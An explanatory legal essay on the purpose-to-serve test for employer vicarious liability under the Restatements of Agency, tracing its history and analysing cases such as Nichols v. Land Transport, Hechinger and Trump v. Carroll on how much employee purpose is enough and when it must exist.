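# The purpose-to-serve test for employee acts in the Restatements of Agency

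## Why employers answer for employees, and where the test comes from

The purpose-to-serve test, which courts also call the motive test, is a rule of American law for deciding when an employer must pay for harm an employee has caused. Roughly, the employer pays only if the employee was acting at least partly to serve the employer. Judges who use the test mostly take their wording from the Restatement of Agency, particularly the 1958 and 2006 editions. The Restatement is a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers.

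A courier company sends a driver out with a van of parcels. He takes a corner too fast and hits a pedestrian. Later on the route he sees a man he has hated since school, gets out and breaks the man's nose. Both victims can sue the driver, but drivers seldom have the money to pay a large judgment, so both would rather sue the company. The pedestrian will almost certainly win that suit, because the driver was delivering parcels when the van hit the pedestrian. The man with the broken nose will probably lose, even though the driver hit him during working hours, on the company's route and in its uniform, because the punch had nothing to do with delivering parcels.

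Both acts are torts, which are civil wrongs, such as assault, negligence or defamation, for which the victim can claim damages. If the company has to pay for either, its liability is vicarious, meaning it is liable for someone else's tort without being at fault itself. Lawyers call the employer's version of this respondeat superior, Latin for "let the superior answer". Direct liability is liability for one's own fault. If the company had hired the driver knowing that he beat people up, the man with the broken nose could sue it for careless hiring without having to show that the driver meant to serve the company.

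Vicarious liability also depends on the relationship between the two parties. Under § 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a principal agrees to have an agent act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. Under § 7.07, only agents whose principal controls, or has the right to control, the "manner and means" of their work are employees. The courier company can tell its driver which streets to take, so he is an employee. The lawyer who defends the company in court is also its agent, but decides how to run the case and so is not an employee in this sense. An agent who works without pay can still make the principal liable. The editions before 2006 and the old cases use "servant" for the employee and "master" for the employer.

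Even for an employee, the company answers only for torts the employee commits within the scope of employment. The dispute over the driver's punch is about where that scope ends.

### From Lord Holt to the frolic

Westbrook (2024) recounts in *From Fidelity to Precarity* that early English common law usually held an employer liable for a servant's tort only if he had specifically authorized it. Chief Justice Holt widened the rule in a series of decisions in the 1690s, and in 1765 William Blackstone set out the master's responsibility in his *Commentaries*. Blackstone's version included a limit, which a Massachusetts court restated in *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842): the master answers for a servant's negligence only if the servant does the damage "while he is actually employed in the master's service".

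Read literally, that limit is about timing, so a punch thrown during working hours would fall within it. The servant's purpose became important in cases of deliberate harm. In *McManus v. Crickett* (1800), a servant deliberately drove his master's carriage into another. Lord Kenyon refused to hold the master liable, reasoning that a servant who loses sight of his task and acts out of his own malice no longer acts on his master's authority.

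Baron Parke gave the idea its lasting phrase in *Joel v Morison* (1834), a case about a servant with a cart. If the servant drove badly while on his master's business, the master had to pay. The master did not have to pay if the servant was on "a frolic of his own" and not on the master's business "at all". Under the words "at all", a servant who mixes some of his master's business with his own pleasure is not on a frolic, and the American drafters adopted much the same standard a century later. English judges still draw a similar line. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a supermarket chain was not liable for an employee who had posted sensitive staff data online. As Dobson explains in *Vicarious liability*, the employee was pursuing a personal vendetta and not his employer's business.

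American courts adopted the rule with the rest of the common law and applied it to carriages and then to railroads. In *Tuller v. Voght* (1851) the Illinois Supreme Court held that at common law a master is liable for a servant's willful trespasses only if the servant commits them in furtherance of the master's business. (The Illinois legislature had already made owners of passenger carriages liable for a driver's willful misconduct.) Six years later the same court made a railroad pay for an employee who assaulted a passenger during an argument over the fare, which, unlike a personal grudge, concerned the railroad's business. Westbrook collects this and several other early railroad cases.

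Today the purpose test mostly protects employers from liability, but in the nineteenth century it also helped make them liable. Some American judges had held that a master was never liable for a servant's willful wrong, even one committed while doing the master's work. Courts abandoned that rule by asking whether the servant meant to further the master's business. If he did, the master could be liable even when the servant acted maliciously.

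### The reasons for making employers pay

Vicarious liability had eminent critics. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1881 that it ran contrary to the "instinct of justice". Thomas Baty, whom Brill quotes in the *Chicago-Kent Law Review*, attributed the doctrine to careless use of precedent and "blind reliance on the slightest word" of Lord Holt.

Defenders of employer liability have given several reasons for it. William O. Douglas, another future justice, argued in 1929 that employers are in the best position to control the risk. Judges in the railroad cases appealed to deterrence, hoping that liability would make companies more vigilant. Liability also helps compensate injured strangers, who may collect nothing from a penniless employee. Dalley (2011) argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that a person who gains from using an agent cannot justly keep the gains and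 refuse the foreseeable costs. DeMott (2014), in *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine*, describes an agent as an extension of the principal, though one who keeps a separate legal personality.

Motive matters most on the last of these views, because a driver who stops to settle an old score is acting for himself rather than extending the company's reach. The benefit argument also gives weight to motive, but less, because Dalley's version depends on what the employer could foresee, and an employer can foresee some privately motivated wrongs. Motive is irrelevant to the compensation argument, because the man with the broken nose has the same medical bills whatever the driver had in mind. The control and deterrence arguments fall in between. A company can do little about a grudge it doesn't know about, but it can screen out violent drivers, whoever they are angry with.

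### The Restatements

By the 1920s the courts of forty-eight states were deciding such cases independently, and lawyers complained that the law had become uncertain and needlessly complex. The American Law Institute, founded in 1923, offered a remedy short of legislation by publishing Restatements of the law. For each field it appoints a Reporter, typically a law professor, who drafts numbered rules with comments and short illustrations. Advisers, the Institute's Council and its members then debate the drafts. A Restatement rule becomes law in a state only when the courts there adopt it, which they often do. The Minnesota Supreme Court, in *Kasner v. Gage* (1968), called the Restatement of Agency "a normative statement of principles" and applied its sections on scope of employment.

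Floyd Mechem, who had written the leading American treatise on agency, began the first Restatement of Agency. Torts were not his main interest; by DeMott's count, only 127 of the treatise's 2,191 pages concern a principal's liability for an agent's torts. When the advisers took up the subject in April 1928, they worked through typewritten suggestions from another adviser, Warren Seavey. Mechem died that December, and Seavey succeeded him and saw the book through to publication in 1933. Seavey is therefore more likely than Mechem to be the source of its approach to employees' torts. At a meeting in August 1928, he had told the other advisers that whoever controls a business and benefits by it should pay for the consequences one would expect of it, and he gave the master-and-servant cases as an example.

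The 1933 edition was meant to organize existing doctrine, not reform it. It contained rules, comments and illustrations but cited no cases. Its central provision, § 228(1), which the Washington Supreme Court quoted in *Brazier v. Betts* (1941), places a servant's conduct within the scope of employment "if, but only if" it meets three conditions: it is of the kind he is employed to perform, it occurs substantially within the authorized time and space limits, and it is "actuated, at least in part, by a purpose to serve the master". Purpose was therefore already a necessary condition in 1933, twenty-five years before the edition that courts now usually cite for it.

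*Brazier* is a simple example of the condition. Aubrey King was floor manager of a roller-skating rink and lived in an apartment in the same building. Some time after three in the morning, with the rink locked, he heard boys loading firewood onto a truck, went out with a revolver and fired three shots. The second went through both legs of a fifteen-year-old boy. A jury awarded the boy $1,000 against the owners of the rink, but the court held that King was performing no duties within the scope of his employment when he fired. His job was to keep order among the skaters, not to guard the premises at night. He had bought the wood for his own stove, and his employers had no interest in it.

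Section 236 covered mixed purposes. Under it, an act may be within the scope of employment although the servant does it partly for himself or for a third person. In *Leuthold v. Goodman* (1945), the same Washington court applied the section to John Prater, a piano dealer's handyman. Prater had taken a load of the shop's rubbish to the dump in the dealer's truck and was driving home, where he was to spend the day rebuilding the truck's body for extra pay. He turned off to pick up his daughter and grandchild for dinner and hit a car. The detour added six blocks to a trip of about nine miles. The court reasoned that Prater was still within the scope of his employment because he had done one job for his employer and was on his way to another, and the private errand in between did not change that.

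Judge Learned Hand considered a harder case in the Second Circuit's *Nelson v. American-West African Line* (1936). A ship's boatswain, or crew foreman, came aboard very drunk, hit a sailor in his bunk with a wooden bench and shouted at him to get up and "turn to" (start work), half an hour before the sailor's watch. Hand cited the new Restatement and wrote that men may vent their spleen on others "and yet mean to further their master's business". He held that the test was whether the boatswain had that intention. The shipowner was liable if the boatswain really meant to send the man to his duties, however foolish his conduct, but not if he was only bullying him. Hand conceded that a jury might be unable to follow the "tangled mazes" of a drunken boatswain's mind, but he sent the case back for a jury to decide what the boatswain had intended.

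Seavey was Reporter again for the second edition. The Institute had decided that its first Restatements were too bare, and it wanted the new series to include more commentary, acknowledge disagreement among courts and discuss policy more openly. The 1958 text kept the purpose condition, and courts in every state have since used that edition on some point. DeMott was Reporter for the third, on which work began in 1995. By then large organizations accounted for much of the economy, and the new edition expressly covers them as both principals and agents. It has 73 sections, down from 528 in the second. It dropped the terms "master" and "servant", which suggested household service and an employer who controlled most of a worker's life. It also replaced the old scope provision, partly because limits of time and place poorly fit the work of managers and professionals.

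The American Law Institute describes the 1958 edition on its *Agency* page as out of print and "completely superseded". Courts do not have to follow the Institute, however, and according to Westbrook several states still prefer the 1958 test for scope of employment, so a lawyer may encounter either version.

Under § 228 of the 1958 edition, a court asks whether the employee's conduct was of the kind the job involved, took place substantially within the job's hours and places, and arose at least partly from a purpose to serve the employer. A further condition applies if the employee intentionally used force. Under § 7.07 of the 2006 edition, a court asks whether the employee was doing assigned work or was engaged in another course of conduct subject to the employer's control, rather than an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

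## Section 228: the employee's state of mind

Section 228(1) of the Second Restatement (1958) sets four conditions. The first three concern the kind of work, its time and place, and the employee's purpose, and they apply to every tort. The fourth applies only if the employee intentionally used force, and it requires that the force was "not unexpectable" by the employer. The man with the broken nose would have to meet all four for the courier company to be liable to him, while the pedestrian needs only the first three because the driver did not mean to hit anyone.

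Conduct must meet every condition to be within the scope of employment, so the man's claim fails if the driver had no purpose of serving the company, regardless of when and where the punch occurred. Section 228(2) restates the rule in the negative. Conduct is outside the scope of employment if it differs in kind from the authorized work, happens far beyond the authorized time or place, or is "too little actuated" by a purpose to serve the employer. The phrase "too little actuated" has itself led to a dispute.

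In *Trump v. Carroll* (2023), Chief Judge Blackburne-Rigsby examined each condition for the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, the highest court on District law. The first condition has to be broader than it sounds, because few employers hire people to commit torts. Under § 229(1), conduct qualifies if it is of the same general nature as the authorized work or incidental to it. Section 229(2) lists factors that help a court decide, including whether employees in that job commonly do such things and whether the employer had reason to expect the act. A plaintiff need not establish every factor. In an earlier case before the court, the District required a police officer to carry his service revolver, and it went off while he was unholstering it at a social gathering. The court upheld the District's liability for the injury because unholstering the gun was incidental to carrying it.

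The second condition is easy to apply to a driver with a shift and a route, but harder to apply to police officers, whom the District has treated as always on duty. The D.C. court asks whether the officer was actually doing police work. An officer in civilian clothes who was attending to his own business before he assaulted someone was outside the scope of his employment. Another off-duty officer, also in civilian clothes, joined a fight after someone attacked fellow officers and the bouncers at a club, and the court held that a jury could find he was doing his duty.

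Under the fourth condition, some states treat an employee's use of force as expectable only if the job itself calls for force. The D.C. court rejected that limit and asks instead whether the employer could have foreseen the force. It also uses foreseeability to decide whether an intentional tort without force, such as defamation, meets the first condition by being the kind of thing the job involved. The majority thought this made the first condition easier for victims to meet, but Judge McLeese, who dissented in part, thought it made the condition harder because it turned one of the § 229 factors into a requirement.

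### Whose purpose counts

The third condition concerns the employee's actual purpose. Comment a to § 235 states, "It is the state of the servant's mind which is material." The employee's visible conduct matters only as evidence of that state of mind.

The employer's wishes therefore do not decide whether an act meets the test. A company may forbid its drivers to argue with customers, but a driver who argues with one to collect an unpaid delivery charge is still trying to serve the company. An accidental benefit to the company is not enough to meet the test. Suppose the courier driver's old enemy now drives for a rival firm, and the broken nose keeps him off the road for a week while the courier company picks up his customers. The company profits, but the driver did not throw the punch for its sake.

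The employee's purpose doesn't have to be sensible. Blackburne-Rigsby expressly declined to add a reasonableness test, under which a court would ask what the employee was trying to do and also whether a reasonable person would have thought it a good idea. Learned Hand had taken the same view in 1936 in the case of the drunken boatswain.

The purpose requirement also applies to the employee's conduct, not to the harm it causes. A driver who takes a corner too fast and hits a pedestrian did not want to hit him or think that doing so would help his employer, but he meets the requirement because he was driving to deliver parcels. Motive therefore seldom comes up in ordinary accident cases. Comment a also helps the plaintiff. When an employee does the kind of act he is authorized to do, at an authorized time and place, there is an inference that he is acting within the scope of his employment.

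The inference can fail, though. Under the same comment, an act is outside the scope if the employee did it for private ends, even if he would have had authority to do the same act for the employer and "outwardly the act appears to be done on the master's account". For example, a store guard may have authority to search suspected shoplifters. He satisfies the purpose condition if he searches a customer because he thinks she has stolen something, but not if he has no such suspicion and wants an excuse to touch her, although the two searches might look the same. The D.C. court considered a similar case in *Brown v. Argenbright Security* (2001). The employee there began the search only after he had reason to believe that the person had taken merchandise, and the court left a jury to decide at what point, if ever, his personal desires had motivated the physical contact.

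### Trump v. Carroll

The D.C. court's long opinion came from a case about spoken and written statements. On 21 June 2019 *New York Magazine* published an excerpt from a book in which the writer E. Jean Carroll accused Donald Trump, then president, of sexually assaulting her in a department-store dressing room in the 1990s. Trump issued a written denial that day, spoke to reporters on 22 June and gave an interview to *The Hill*, a political newspaper, on 24 June. He said that the assault had never happened, that Carroll was trying to sell a new book and that she was "not my type". In November she sued him for defamation in a New York state court.

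The scope of a president's employment became decisive because of the Westfall Act, a 1988 federal statute that protects federal employees from personal liability for many torts they commit within the scope of their employment. If the Attorney General certifies that the employee was acting within that scope, the case moves to federal court and the United States replaces the employee as defendant, though a judge may review the certification. The victim can then recover from the government for many torts, but not for defamation, because the United States has not consented to defamation suits. Replacing Trump with the United States would therefore have ended Carroll's case without a decision on whether he had defamed her.

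This reversed the usual positions of the parties. An injured plaintiff normally argues that the employee was serving the employer, because the employer has the money to pay damages. Carroll had to argue that Trump was not serving his employer, and Trump and the Justice Department had to argue that he was.

In 2020 a federal trial judge in New York ruled for Carroll on two grounds: a president is not an employee under the Act, and Trump's remarks were outside the scope of his office anyway. In *Carroll v. Trump* (2022), the Second Circuit reversed the first ruling and vacated the second. Everyone accepted that D.C. law governed the scope question, but the appeals judges were unsure what that law was, so they asked the D.C. court. As the Second Circuit (2023) later explained, the District's cases seemed to alternate between two rules. Under the narrower rule, an employer was liable for an intentional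 tort only if the tort benefited the employer or was meant to, while the broader rule covered any intentional tort that was fairly part of the risks of the employer's activity. In a brief supporting Carroll, the D.C. Office of the Attorney General argued for the narrower rule and said that conduct from purely personal motives falls outside the scope of employment.

On 13 April 2023 the D.C. court, sitting en banc (as a full court), confirmed that the District follows § 228, though it reads some of the conditions generously. It divided the purpose condition into elements that a plaintiff must prove. "Purpose" is whether the employee was in fact trying to serve the employer, "quantum" is how much of that purpose he needed, and "timing" is when he needed it. In explaining the purpose element, the court disavowed its statement in *Weinberg v. Johnson* (1986) that the test for scope of employment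 was "an objective one". Blackburne-Rigsby wrote that the focus is on the employee's subjective state of mind.

The court declined to decide what Trump's state of mind had been, because that was for the factfinder (a jury, or a judge hearing evidence) and the parties disputed the record. The judges also suspected that important facts had emerged since the question reached them, particularly in Trump's deposition. Trump had made the statements in different settings, so his purpose might have differed between the written denial and the interview.

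The court also declined to adopt a rule that elected officials are always at work when they speak to the press. A federal appeals court had held in 2006 that a congressman, Cass Ballenger, was acting within the scope of his employment when he made allegedly defamatory comments to a reporter, but undisputed evidence in that case showed that he had meant to serve his constituents. Given comment a, the refusal seems right. Presidents plainly do speak to reporters, which goes a long way toward meeting the first condition but is only evidence for the third.

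### What happened to the question afterwards

The Second Circuit sent the case back to the trial judge to apply the clarified law, but the judge never did. In July 2023 the Justice Department withdrew its certification. The fullest account of its reasons here comes from later government lawyers who opposed the withdrawal. Mooppan, Shumate and colleagues (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, describe it as extremely rare and mistaken. By their account, the Department conceded that Trump's comments concerned his fitness for office but concluded that his motive was personal. It cited the alleged history between him and Carroll, the tone of some remarks, and his continued denials after leaving office. This is the sort of evidence the D.C. court had invited. Because Trump kept saying much the same thing after he left office, he may not have been saying it to serve his employer while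 he was president, although he could have had both motives then.

Without the certification, the suit proceeded against Trump personally. The trial judge held him liable based on a jury's verdict in a related case, and in early 2024 a second jury, which decided only damages, awarded Carroll $83.3 million. Trump appealed and won re-election while the appeal was pending. In April 2025 his new Attorney General certified the same statements again. The Second Circuit refused to substitute the United States, because the new certification came after trial and the government had given up its chance to make one earlier. The court did not decide whether the statements were within the scope of his office.

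Judge Menashi, dissenting when the full Second Circuit declined to rehear the case in April 2026, thought the scope question was "not a difficult" one, since a president who makes public communications is carrying out official responsibilities. Carroll's lawyer Roberta Kaplan, in a statement that Law & Crime published, relied on Judge Chin's dissent from the 2022 decision, which concluded, as she put it, that Trump "was not serving any purpose of the federal government". At least as the government's lawyers summarize his argument, Menashi inferred from the kind of act alone that it was within the scope of employment, an inference the D.C. court had declined to make automatic.

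In July 2026, Trump and the Justice Department each asked the Supreme Court to throw out the $83.3 million award. *Trump and DOJ ask Supreme Court to toss $83 million defamation verdict* (Whitehurst and Neumeister, 2026) reported that the justices had refused in June to hear Trump's appeal in the related case, where a jury found him liable for sexual abuse and defamation and awarded $5 million. The government's petition is about when an Attorney General may certify, and Trump's relies on presidential immunity. The justices were due to consider both petitions at their private conference on 4 December 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Justices to consider disputes over transgender servicemembers, E. Jean Carroll’s jury award* (2026). More than seven years after Trump spoke, the courts had still not applied the clarified purpose test to his statements.

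### How a plaintiff proves a motive

The employee can testify about what he was trying to do, but the jury doesn't have to believe him. It may also infer his purpose from the circumstances, including events long before or long after the tort. Even Judge McLeese, who disagreed with the majority about when the purpose must exist, agreed that such evidence can help show what the purpose was.

An earlier grievance between the employee and the victim suggests that the job merely gave the employee an opportunity to act on it. The D.C. court found that an off-duty police officer was "bent on personal vengeance for a perceived personal affront" and held that he was outside the scope of his employment. By contrast, in a 1939 case everyone agreed that the employee and the customer had never met before, which makes a private grudge less likely.

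A quarrel about the job is evidence that the employee acted to serve the employer. If the courier driver hits a customer who refuses to pay for a delivery, the argument that led to the blow was about the company's money, even though the blow alone looks like bad temper. Blackburne-Rigsby warned that a jury that looked only at the blow might take it for a private matter. But the quarrel does not prove a purpose to serve the employer, because the driver may have started out trying to collect the money and then hit the customer over an insult.

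Extreme violence, however, is evidence that an employee has departed from his employment. Under comment f to § 245, the Restatement's section on force, this is so if he acts outrageously or punishes someone "out of all proportion to the necessities of his master's business". The reasoning is that people trying to get a job done usually stop when it is done. But a loyal employee can also be brutal, so a jury can find that he meant a savage act to serve his employer.

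The employee's own account of his purpose deserves some suspicion, because he often has a reason to favor one answer. A federal employee sued for an ordinary tort can escape personal liability by saying that he acted for the government. In Trump's case, $83.3 million depended on that question. A private employee usually has no such escape, because he is liable either way, and his employer is liable with him only if he acted within the scope of employment. But he may want to keep his job, which gives him a reason to say that he acted for purely personal reasons. If the courier driver says so and the jury believes him, the company owes nothing under this rule, and the man with the broken nose has a judgment against someone who probably can't pay it. The D.C. court would let the jury hear about these incentives too. That seems right, but under a test of actual purpose the best-informed witness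 often still has a stake in the answer.

### A stabbing at a red light

In some cases the evidence of motive is so one-sided that the court decides the question without a jury. On 11 November 1996 Robert Nichols was driving his pickup truck west on Route 9 in eastern Maine. Oscar Gonzalez was behind him in a tractor-trailer belonging to Gonzalez's employer, Land Transport. Gonzalez followed too closely and tried several times to pass where passing was illegal, nearly causing a collision. Nichols twice made an obscene gesture. When both men stopped at a red light in the town of Brewer, Gonzalez got out and attacked Nichols with a rubber-coated metal cable. Nichols briefly got the better of him but then fell, and Gonzalez stabbed him in the thigh.

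Nichols sued Land Transport in federal court, claiming only that Gonzalez had acted within the scope of his employment. A magistrate judge dismissed the claim without a trial, and the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England, affirmed. In *Nichols v. Land Transport Corporation*, Judge Lipez (2000) found that Maine follows § 228 and rested the decision entirely on its third condition. The record contained no evidence that Gonzalez had meant to serve Land Transport when he fought and stabbed Nichols, and Nichols did not seriously argue that he had. Judge Lipez did not consider whether a trucking company should expect road rage, or whether fighting at a traffic light is the kind of thing truckers do.

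Nichols argued instead that he didn't need to show purpose if the assault grew out of a dispute connected with the job and happened within working limits of time and place. He could cite decisions from Florida, Minnesota, Arkansas and California, and the quarrel did grow out of the way Gonzalez was driving his employer's truck. But under comment f to § 245, the employer is not liable if the employee has no intent to act on its behalf, even if the events that made the employee angry arose while he was doing his job. Lipez concluded that the states on Nichols's side had rejected the Restatement's purpose condition, and he saw no reason to think that Maine would join them.

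Nichols relied heavily on *Weinberg v. Johnson*, the D.C. decision whose "objective" language the D.C. court disowned in 2023. A laundromat employee had argued with a customer about missing shirts and then shot him as he was leaving, and the court let a jury decide whether the shooting was within the scope of employment. It reasoned that the purpose condition had expanded to cover torts arising from a dispute that the employee first took up on the employer's behalf. Lipez regarded this as a clear departure from the Restatement. He added that *Weinberg* would not have helped Nichols anyway, because the laundromat employee was dealing with a complaint about the laundry when the argument started, while Gonzalez was not acting for Land Transport when he got out of his truck.

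Lipez cited a very similar case, *Kuehn v. White* (1979), from the Washington Court of Appeals. A motorist made, or seemed to make, the same gesture at a truck driver who had been passing recklessly. Both pulled over, and the driver beat him with a two-foot metal pipe. The trucking company won without a trial because the evidence showed that the driver had acted out of personal anger. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, New Hampshire's courts have made the same distinction. In 1895 they allowed a claim against a railroad because a jury could find that the employee had committed the assault to further the railroad's business. In 1947 they rejected a claim against a shoe company because there was no evidence that a worker who assaulted a colleague had meant to benefit the company.

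Nichols would probably have had a better claim if the tractor-trailer had hit his pickup during one of the illegal attempts to pass. Gonzalez would still have been driving the company's truck along its route, and a jury could easily have found that he was hurrying to finish the trip, despite his anger at Nichols.

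## How much purpose is enough, and at what moment

Oscar Gonzalez was not trying to serve Land Transport when he stabbed Robert Nichols, so the First Circuit did not have to decide how much purpose to serve is enough. In many quarrels, though, the employee has two motives. Suppose a customer refuses to pay the courier driver for a delivery and calls him a thief, and the driver hits the customer, partly to get the money and partly because of the insult.

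Under § 228(1)(c) of the Second Restatement, a purpose to serve the company need only have moved the driver "at least in part" when he threw that punch. Under comment b to § 236, the company is still liable even if his private motive was predominant, as long as the purpose of serving the company moved him "to any appreciable extent". But under § 228(2), the punch is outside the scope of employment if it was "too little actuated" by that purpose.

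If the driver mostly wanted revenge but also badly wanted the money, all three provisions support liability. They conflict if he wanted the money only slightly. He then acted in part to serve the company, which satisfies § 228(1)(c), but a jury could also find him "too little actuated" by that purpose. Treating § 228(2) as an additional requirement for the victim to meet doesn't resolve the conflict, because § 228(1) puts conduct within the scope of employment "if, but only if" it meets the listed conditions, and "if" means that meeting them is enough. To make the two subsections consistent, a court has to read "in part" as "in more than trivial part" or read "too little" as "not at all".

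### Mixed motives in practice

Courts left this contradiction unresolved for decades because they could usually decide a case without addressing it. In the D.C. Court of Appeals' *Hechinger Co. v. Johnson* (2000), James Johnson, a lawyer, was buying lumber at a home-improvement store when other customers gave him about five scraps of wood. The cashier wanted him to pay for the scraps and telephoned for someone in charge. A man in a Hechinger smock came over, told Johnson that the store did not give away wood, argued with him about how he had got it and struck him in the chest. Johnson fell, hit his head on the counter and suffered permanent brain damage. A jury awarded him $2 million.

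The D.C. Court of Appeals upheld the award. It held that an employer is liable if the employee acts partly in its interest, even if a personal motive such as revenge also prompts him. The jury could reasonably conclude that the employee wanted to make Johnson pay for wood that the employee thought was the store's. The court did not ask how much of his motive was to get payment and how much was anger. In 2022 the Second Circuit cited *Hechinger* as one of the cases that had "stretched employer benefit very far". The employee may well have hit Johnson to win the argument about payment, though the store gained nothing from the blow.

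The test is harder for victims of sexual assault to meet, because the private motive is so obvious. In *Brown v. Argenbright Security, Inc.* (2001), a supermarket employee told a security guard that a twelve-year-old girl and her friends had stolen candy. The girl testified that the guard pulled her into the security booth and touched her breasts and genital area while searching her. He denied searching her at all. The trial judge ruled for the security company without a trial, reasoning that a sexual assault is always solely for the employee's own benefit. The D.C. Court of Appeals rejected that as too broad. It thought the vast majority of sexual assaults probably arise from purely personal motives, but a guard who searches a suspected shoplifter might also be looking for stolen goods, so a jury had to decide.

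### Can a purpose be too small?

All eight judges in *Trump v. Carroll* accepted that an employer can be liable when the employee's private motive predominates. They split seven to one over whether a real but trivial purpose to serve the employer is enough.

Blackburne-Rigsby, for the majority, kept both phrases from § 228. The employee must have had some discernible purpose to serve the employer, and it must have been "more than an insignificant interest". She declined to specify the threshold and left the factfinder to decide "whether it is sensible to hold an employer liable" given the strength of that purpose. She conceded that the District's pattern jury instructions, the standard wording that judges read to juries, did not mention "too little actuated". But pattern instructions are not law, and in her view the District's cases had always left this sort of judgment to juries.

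Judge McLeese would have discarded the phrase "too little actuated" as "confusing and unnecessary". He pointed out that it conflicts with comment b to § 236 and with comment e to § 219, which describes employees outside the scope of employment as those acting "solely for their own purposes". Since 1895 the District's own courts had repeatedly held that employees who acted "wholly" or "solely" for themselves were outside the scope of employment, and in several cases they used Learned Hand's formula from the case of the drunken boatswain, "not done for the employer at all". A few opinions had quoted "too little actuated", but only in passing, including a D.C. Court of Appeals opinion about two delivery men who had allegedly stolen jewelry while installing a washing machine. McLeese found only one case in which that court had squarely considered how to instruct a jury on the subject, and there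 it had approved the words "at least in part" and "any".

McLeese also looked outside the District. Utah requires the employee to have been "motivated at least to some degree" by the employer's interest, and New York excludes only acts done from "wholly personal motives". He found no other court that would instruct a jury to find an employer not liable because the employee's partial purpose to serve the employer was insignificant, and no pattern jury instruction to that effect.

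The Third Restatement had already dropped the phrase for the same reason. Comment b to § 7.07 says that the 1958 formulations "are not entirely consistent", since an employee could have some purpose to serve the employer and still be "too little actuated" by that purpose. The new text excludes conduct only when the employee does not intend it to serve "any purpose of the employer", a standard the drafters believed most courts already applied. The contradiction was part of a wider problem. According to Employer-Employee Law's *Section 24 Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2008), the 1958 edition spread the subject over too many sections, which said "similar but not identical things".

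The authorities in McLeese's survey are a little less one-sided than he presented them. The majority cited a Wisconsin decision, *Olson v. Connerly* (1990), which excludes conduct that is either "too little actuated" by service to the employer or undertaken entirely for the employee himself. Wisconsin therefore seems to treat these as separate grounds, although the majority did not show that any Wisconsin jury has cleared an employer because the employee's purpose to serve was real but too small. One of McLeese's examples, a Virginia model instruction that uses the words "to some extent", is also weak. According to *Respondeat Superior Updates from the District of Columbia and Virginia*, Virginia's highest court held in 1948 that the test of liability "is not the motive of the employee". It held a bus company liable for its driver's assault on another motorist in a traffic dispute, under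 a rule that would have helped Nichols in Maine.

Even so, McLeese has the stronger argument about authority. Geistfeld (2024), in the *New York University Law Review*, also describes the prevailing rule as excluding torts "wholly motivated by personal reasons".

The majority's policy argument is also weak. A jury that asks whether it would be "sensible" to hold the employer liable has no rule to apply, and McLeese complained that he could see no basis on which jurors should make such a judgment. The majority could have told jurors to ask whether the employee would have done the same thing without any thought of the employer, since to be "actuated" by a purpose is to be moved by it. If the courier driver would have hit the customer for the insult alone, his faint wish for the money perhaps made no difference. But that test would also excuse the company when the driver had two strong motives,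 either of which was enough to make him throw the punch, and comment b to § 236 seems to make the company liable in that case.

Leaving the threshold to a jury also fits poorly with the case that prompted the opinion. Zuckerman Spaeder's *Trump v. Carroll, Part III*, a commentary from a Washington law firm, argues that scope of employment could never be a jury issue in a case like Carroll's. The question is irrelevant if the president is the defendant personally, and if the United States replaces him, the judge must dismiss the claim. A judge would therefore have to decide how much purpose is enough, and the court that issued the opinion declined to set a threshold.

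### The meaning of "appreciable"

Several states use the wording of § 236 comment b and require that the employee meant to serve the employer to an "appreciable extent". The majority cited Texas and Indiana decisions that use this wording, and argued that an employee's purpose to serve could be partial without being appreciable. McLeese cited a 2022 Montana decision with the same wording to support the view that any partial purpose is enough.

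Both readings are possible because "appreciable" has two ordinary meanings, "large enough to notice" and "fairly large". On the first meaning, the standard is almost the same as "any purpose", since a plaintiff can't prove a purpose that nobody can detect. On the second, the majority is right that some real purposes are too small to meet the standard.

The context suggests that "appreciable" means "large enough to notice". Comment b's full phrase is "to any appreciable extent", and it follows a sentence that allows the private motive to predominate. "Any" would be an odd word to put before a demanding minimum. The court in the Montana case also used "at least partially motivated", apparently to state the same test.

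The choice of words probably changes few verdicts. Jurors who think the driver barely cared about the money may well decide that he didn't care about it at all, in which case the company wins under either standard. The wording matters more to the lawyers. Under the majority's instruction, the company's lawyer can argue that the driver was not serving the company or, failing that, was not serving it enough. Under McLeese's rule, the lawyer can make only the first argument.

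### When the employee must have the purpose

An employee's motives can also change during a quarrel. The courier driver may begin by asking for the money and, a minute later, want only to hurt the man who insulted him. If the driver hits him then, the outcome may depend on whether the jury has to consider the driver's motive when he asked for the money or when he threw the punch.

The Second Restatement looks to the employee's purpose at the moment of the blow. Comment f to § 245, on which Lipez relied in *Nichols*, excuses the employer if the employee does not mean to act for it when he strikes. An older decision on District law, *M.J. Uline Co. v. Cashdan* (1948), likewise looked to the "moment when he struck the blow".

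That rule is clear, but applying it can require dividing a single incident into separate acts. A guard may throw the first punch to subdue a struggling thief and the fifth because he is enjoying himself. Read strictly, comment f would make his employer liable for injuries from the first punch but not the fifth, and a jury would have to decide which punch caused which injury.

The District's courts moved away from it through cases about quarrels with customers. In the D.C. Court of Appeals' *Weinberg v. Johnson* (1986), the laundromat case that Lipez refused to follow in *Nichols*, the trial judge had told the jury that it could find the shooting within the scope of employment if the employee fired at least in part to serve the laundromat, or if the shooting was "the outgrowth of a job-related controversy". The appeals court approved the instruction. It admitted that, outside a robbery or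 burglary, it is "difficult, if not impossible" to believe that anyone shoots a customer to further the employer's interest, so it looked at the purpose behind the argument over the missing shirts instead of the shot. The owner could still avoid liability if the shooting was unforeseeable, but the jury found against him, and the court upheld an award of $2 million.

*Weinberg* relied on an even more striking case, *Lyon v. Carey*, in which a trucking company was liable for a delivery man's sexual assault on a customer after an argument about paying by personal check. *Boykin v. District of Columbia* (1984) marked the limit of the rule. The coordinator of a program for blind and deaf students took a student for a walk, supposedly to train her to avoid obstacles, and sexually assaulted her. There had been no dispute about the school's business, and the court called the assault a "personal adventure".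 In 1993 the D.C. Circuit, a federal court that had to apply District law in another case, thought the argument against letting a jury find liability was "not without convincing force", but concluded that *Weinberg* seemed to require the opposite result.

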